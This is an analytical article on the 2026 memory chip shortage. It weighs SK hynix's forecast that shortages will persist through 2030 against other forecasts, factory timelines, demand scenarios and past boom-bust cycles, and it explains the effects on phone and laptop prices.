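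In a survey by Techarc and the technology channel Trakin Tech, 48 per cent of respondents said they would postpone a purchase until prices settled, and 6 per cent said they would choose a second-hand phone. Pathak expected the refurbished and second-hand market to grow by 13 per cent. Naidu reports that people were keeping their phones longer and that more buyers than usual were falling behind on instalments.

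The weaker rupee has made the problem worse, because phone makers pay for memory in dollars. Techarc put the currency's recent decline at about 5 per cent a year. If a Rs 10,000 phone contained Rs 8,000 of parts priced in dollars, a fall of that size would add about Rs 420 to their cost. In Pathak's example, the cost of memory rose by Rs 3,500 to 3,800, which includes some effect of the weaker rupee. Madhur Singhal of the consultancy Praxis Global Alliance also attributed most of the recent increase in retail prices to memory, and the rest to the currency and other components.

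### Tariffs and other causes

Tariffs are a poor explanation for price rises in many countries at once, because a US import duty can raise the price of a phone in New York but doesn't apply to one sold in Delhi. Tariffs also can't explain why memory has become a larger share of the cost of parts. However, a tariff based on a device's value can add to the price increase buyers face when memory costs rise. If memory raises a laptop's import value from $500 to $600, a 10 per cent duty rises from $50 to $60.

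Other parts have also become more expensive. Baburajan mentions processors and ceramic capacitors, the tiny parts that steady the voltage in a circuit. Counterpoint's figures suggest that these increases have mattered more for mid-range phones than for low-end ones. It estimated that the total cost of parts for mid-range phones rose 52 per cent in the year to the second quarter, with memory making up 40 per cent of the new total. If memory was 15 per cent of the total a year earlier, the other parts became about 7 per cent more expensive. For low-end phones, Counterpoint attributed almost the whole increase to memory. The reported rises in TSMC's wafer prices come later and are much smaller, at about $2 to $7 for an iPhone processor.

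Omdia also blamed geopolitical uncertainty for manufacturers' move away from cheap phones. War in the Middle East may have raised some costs and made people more cautious about spending, but memory prices were rising before it began. Tom's Hardware reported that IDC had forecast higher PC prices and lower shipments before the conflict escalated.

In 2026, phone and laptop prices rose while sales fell, as happens when a product becomes more expensive to make. Strong demand would normally have raised both. Weak demand has probably added to the fall in shipments. In China, phone sales during the November shopping festival were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. Lower demand on its own, however, would have pushed prices down.

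## How far to trust the forecast of a memory shortage through 2030

The forecast comes from SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker that supplies Apple and Nvidia. It published its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026, in a release with the heading "Memory supply shortage to persist through 2030", which TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* quotes. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won, about $78 billion, and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 80 per cent.

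SK hynix expects supply to grow slowly because the newest manufacturing processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. It expects demand to keep growing because AI makes businesses more productive and brings in new revenue, which pays for more data centres, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026), a nearly complete Chinese version of the release. Ordinary businesses and governments have now joined a few large technology companies in investing. The company expects self-driving cars and robots to need more memory later.

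董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported that Woo Hyun Kim, the chief financial officer, cited growth forecasts on a call with investors the same day. Cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60 per cent in 2027, and the market for AI data-centre infrastructure by about 40 per cent a year until 2030, according to the forecasts he cited. He expected phone and PC shipments to fall, but by too little to offset the growth in AI.

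### What SK hynix has sold and what it expects to sell

The forecast of a shortage through 2030 is for the whole memory market. SK hynix's long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, but they don't extend to 2030 at that scale. The release says only that these customers include cloud companies, so some may make phones or PCs, although *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) described all 14 as cloud companies.

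On the call, SK hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029. *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) shortened this to "sold out", but the company had included demand still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. It thought those negotiations were very likely to lead to orders because customers had shared specific purchasing plans. However, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) reported that SK hynix plans to keep the contracted share at a similar level in later years and use the rest of its capacity flexibly as the market changes. That remaining capacity is not yet committed to buyers.

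The company also told investors that customers were asking for more than twice as much as it could supply. This almost certainly refers to HBM alone, because 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, place the remark in an answer about customers who want HBM stacks with fewer layers. 董's headline applies it to demand in general.

Requests can also exaggerate demand. A customer that needs 100 stacks but doubts that any supplier will deliver in full may ask two suppliers for 100 each, doubling its apparent demand. Some of the excess demand is real, though. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, Samsung has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, at the prices it wanted, and its main customers are still asking for more.

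The forecast is weakest for NAND flash. SK hynix's wording covers all memory, including NAND flash, but the sold-out claim covers only DRAM and HBM. TrendForce expects a surplus of NAND flash in 2027.

### How the date moved from 2027 to 2030

In October 2025, SK hynix expected the supply of HBM to stay tight through 2027, according to Asiae's *SK Hynix* (2025). Hardware Compass' *SK hynix* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, reported that the company later expected conventional DRAM to stay tight until 2028. On 27 August 2026, chief executive Kwak Noh-Jung said at a ceremony for its new Indiana plant that he expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

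The date therefore moved by three years in ten months, while the forecast widened from HBM to all memory. SK hynix had good reason to revise it because demand had grown much faster than the industry expected. But the 2025 forecast was too short by years, and the shortage could easily end years earlier than SK hynix predicted in 2026. Kwak told reporters that nobody knows exactly how long the shortage will last, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026), a blog summary of a Korean news report.

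### What other companies and analysts expect

Micron is about as confident as SK hynix, but it hasn't named a year. Wallstreetcn reported that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, could not see when supply and demand would return to balance, even counting the factory space the whole industry plans to add. Samsung looks only as far as 2028 and cites market-research firms.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
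|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | October 2026 | Demand for memory exceeds supply through 2030 |
| Micron | September 2026 | Supply tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, with no return to balance in sight |
| Samsung | October 2026 | Supply still tight in 2028 |
| Nvidia | August 2026 | Its own supplies, including memory, short until at least January 2028 |
| TrendForce | Late 2026 | NAND flash surplus in 2027, first broad fall in conventional DRAM prices in early 2028 |

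The three memory makers all profit from high prices, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Nvidia's view carries more weight because Nvidia buys memory and would rather pay less for it. C.J. Muse, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor, also expects a long boom, according to MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026). He argues that makers can't add capacity quickly because they now wait one to two years for manufacturing equipment.

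The forecast of a DRAM shortage thus has broad support for 2027 and reasonable support for 2028. TrendForce forecasts lower DRAM prices in 2028, which suggests that supply will be catching up with demand by then, though prices can start to fall before a shortage ends. Much less evidence supports SK hynix's forecast for 2029 and 2030.

### New factories and Chinese supply

Samsung told investors in July that a new factory takes more than three years to reach production, Wallstreetcn reported. In October, Samsung added that the industry would invest much more in 2027, but this would hardly raise output in 2028. Samsung also expects the shortage to last because the next two generations of HBM will have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, so each wafer will provide less HBM than it otherwise would, according to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026).

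On Samsung's timetable, factories started in 2026 and 2027 would begin production in 2029 or 2030. The largest additions to supply could therefore arrive in the years for which SK hynix's forecast has the least support.

Some of SK hynix's expansion will come sooner. The company expects its M15X factory in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (财联社, 2026) reported that production at its new Korean complex should begin in February 2027. In August, the board approved investments of 54.3 trillion won, about $38 billion, through 2031. SK hynix plans to start volume production at its Indiana plant in the third quarter of 2029, but the plant won't add any wafers because it will only stack and package DRAM made in South Korea.

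Existing factories can also produce more as makers move to newer processes. SK hynix expected to ship about 25 per cent more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, partly because of M15X. Kim expects the whole market to grow by roughly the same percentage in 2027.

Chinese makers are expanding too. CXMT, which had about 4 per cent of the world DRAM market in mid-2025, filed that December to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4 billion, in Shanghai, mainly to upgrade its production lines and technology. If CXMT makes 5 per cent of the world's DRAM and doubles its output, world supply will rise by 5 per cent, which could end a small shortage but not a large one. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), the main Chinese maker of NAND flash, is building another factory in Wuhan.

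American export controls make it hard for both companies to buy the most advanced equipment, so they are more likely to add ordinary memory than the newest HBM. That would still help phone makers, because extra LPDDR from CXMT would replace some of what the larger companies no longer make for cheap phones.

### What happens if AI spending slows

How long the shortage lasts depends heavily on how fast demand grows. Suppose DRAM supply is 10 per cent below demand in 2026 and then grows by 25 per cent a year, about the rate Kim expects for 2027. The table shows supply as a percentage of demand.

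| Annual growth in demand | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 98 | 106 | 126 |
| 20 per cent | 94 | 98 | 106 |
| 25 per cent | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 per cent | 87 | 83 | 77 |

If demand grows by 15 per cent a year, the shortage ends in 2028, and at 20 per cent it ends in 2029. It lasts through 2030 only if demand grows by about 22 per cent a year or more. That rate is well below the 40 per cent a year that Kim cited for AI infrastructure, but phones and PCs still use a lot of DRAM, and their makers are cutting back.

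Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reported that investors feared delays in building data centres and poor returns would slow AI spending. SK hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9 per cent on the day of its results. South Korea's central bank estimated that the country's exports could be up to $100 billion below its forecast if large American technology companies cut back. Samsung also announced a record profit a day after SK hynix's results, but its shares fell (The Irish Times, *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening*, 2026).

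MarketWatch reported that SK hynix's share price was only 3.1 times its forecast earnings per share for 2027. If the company earned that much every year, about three years of profit would equal its market value. Investors therefore seem to expect profits to fall long before the end of the decade. They may be wrong, and profits could also fall during a shortage if memory became cheaper.

In August, Kwak saw no clear signs of a downturn. He expected that in any slowdown, demand would grow more slowly rather than drop sharply. In the table, however, slower growth is enough to end the shortage.

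### Memory's past cycles

SK hynix gains when buyers fear a long shortage. A cloud company that expects memory to stay scarce until 2030 has more reason to sign a five-year contract, pay a deposit and accept a high price. The forecast could still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to how SK hynix spends its own money.

SK hynix planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and expects to spend much more in 2027. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, two and a half times its capacity spending. Much of that money comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, a Japanese maker of NAND flash, and slow construction limits how much SK hynix can usefully spend in a year, so the large payout doesn't necessarily mean the company doubts future demand.

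The industry's history is a stronger reason for caution. In the third quarter of 2018, SK hynix made a then-record operating profit, with a margin of 57 per cent. A year later its margin was 7 per cent and its operating profit had fallen by 93 per cent. It recovered, then made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023.

These slumps follow periods of high prices, which lead all the makers to expand at once. Much of the new output then arrives together, sometimes after demand has weakened. Buyers who had been stockpiling use some of their stock and order less. A phone maker that uses a million memory chips a week and cuts its stock from 13 weeks' supply to eight over a quarter will buy 8 million chips in that time instead of 13 million, even if it makes as many phones as before.

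At present margins, memory prices could fall a long way before makers had to cut production. At an operating margin of 80 per cent, SK hynix spends $20 for every $100 of memory it sells. If its prices halved and its costs stayed the same, its margin would still be 60 per cent.

SK hynix said in October 2025 that this boom was different from the one eight years earlier. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, broadly agrees that contracts are replacing the old boom-and-bust cycle, but adds "for now".

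### SK hynix's answers to fears of a glut

Part of SK hynix's case is that memory is becoming less interchangeable. It is developing custom HBM with large customers, and a maker that designs a product for one buyer is less likely to build up unsold stock. However, customisation mainly affects the base die at the bottom of the stack. If an AI company cut its orders, SK hynix could use the wafers for ordinary DRAM instead, and the extra supply would lower prices for phone and PC makers.

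SK hynix's long-term agreements offer firmer protection. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), they typically run for five years, and prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. Customers also pay deposits. These terms should make a sudden collapse in revenue less likely, but nearly half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is not under signed contracts, and contract prices can still fall to the bottom of the agreed range.

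Micron's contracts are stricter in one respect, because customers must pay even if they don't take the memory. Its 26 agreements are worth about $150 billion in future sales. Customers have backed about a fifth of that, $32 billion, mostly with cash deposits. The rest depends on customers being able and willing to pay for several years, which they might not be if AI companies ran short of money.

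SK hynix also plans to expand in phases. 권 and 박 reported that it would put up the buildings at Yongin and at another Cheongju factory, M17, sooner than planned, but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand required. This would let it stop before spending most of the money. The plan also suggests that SK hynix doesn't treat demand in 2030 as certain.

Phasing has limits, because SK hynix must order some machines a year or two before it knows how much memory customers will want. One company's restraint also won't prevent a glut if its rivals keep expanding. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) puts Micron's latest gross margin at 87 per cent, which gives Micron a strong reason to sell as much as it can make.

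The company's last argument is that more factories won't increase supply proportionately, because HBM and other advanced products need more wafers and more processing for the same number of bits. This is true as long as customers keep buying HBM. If they bought less of it, the same factories could produce far more conventional DRAM, which would make a glut worse.

### Why a shortage need not keep prices rising

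SK hynix uses "shortage" to mean that customers want to buy more memory at current prices than makers can deliver. Such a shortage can keep prices high without making them rise further. Suppose buyers want 110 gigabytes at $20 per gigabyte and makers produce 100. A year later, buyers want 132 gigabytes at the same price and makers produce 120. The shortage is the same proportion of supply as before, so it puts no new pressure on the price. If makers produced 126 gigabytes instead, there would still be a shortage, but buyers would have less reason to outbid one another, and the price could fall.

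Long-term agreements also slow price rises, because a seller can't charge more than the top of the agreed range. High prices reduce demand too, because phone makers put less memory in each phone and drop their cheapest models.

Even AI companies are finding ways to use less memory. A 12-layer HBM4 stack with 3-gigabyte dies holds 36 gigabytes. If each HBM4E die holds 4 gigabytes, an eight-layer stack will hold 32, which is 11 per cent less memory with a third fewer dies. SK hynix sees the switch to shorter stacks as a sign of scarcity, since customers want more stacks from a limited supply of dies, and says its long-term outlook for HBM hasn't changed.

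DRAM prices could stay almost flat in the second half of 2027, as TrendForce forecasts, even if the shortage lasts until 2030. But stable prices wouldn't make phones and laptops cheaper.

HBM, the memory used in AI chips, could become considerably more expensive in 2027 even if the price of phone memory hardly changes. SK hynix has agreed 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, and it expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly. Micron has also agreed much higher HBM prices for 2027.
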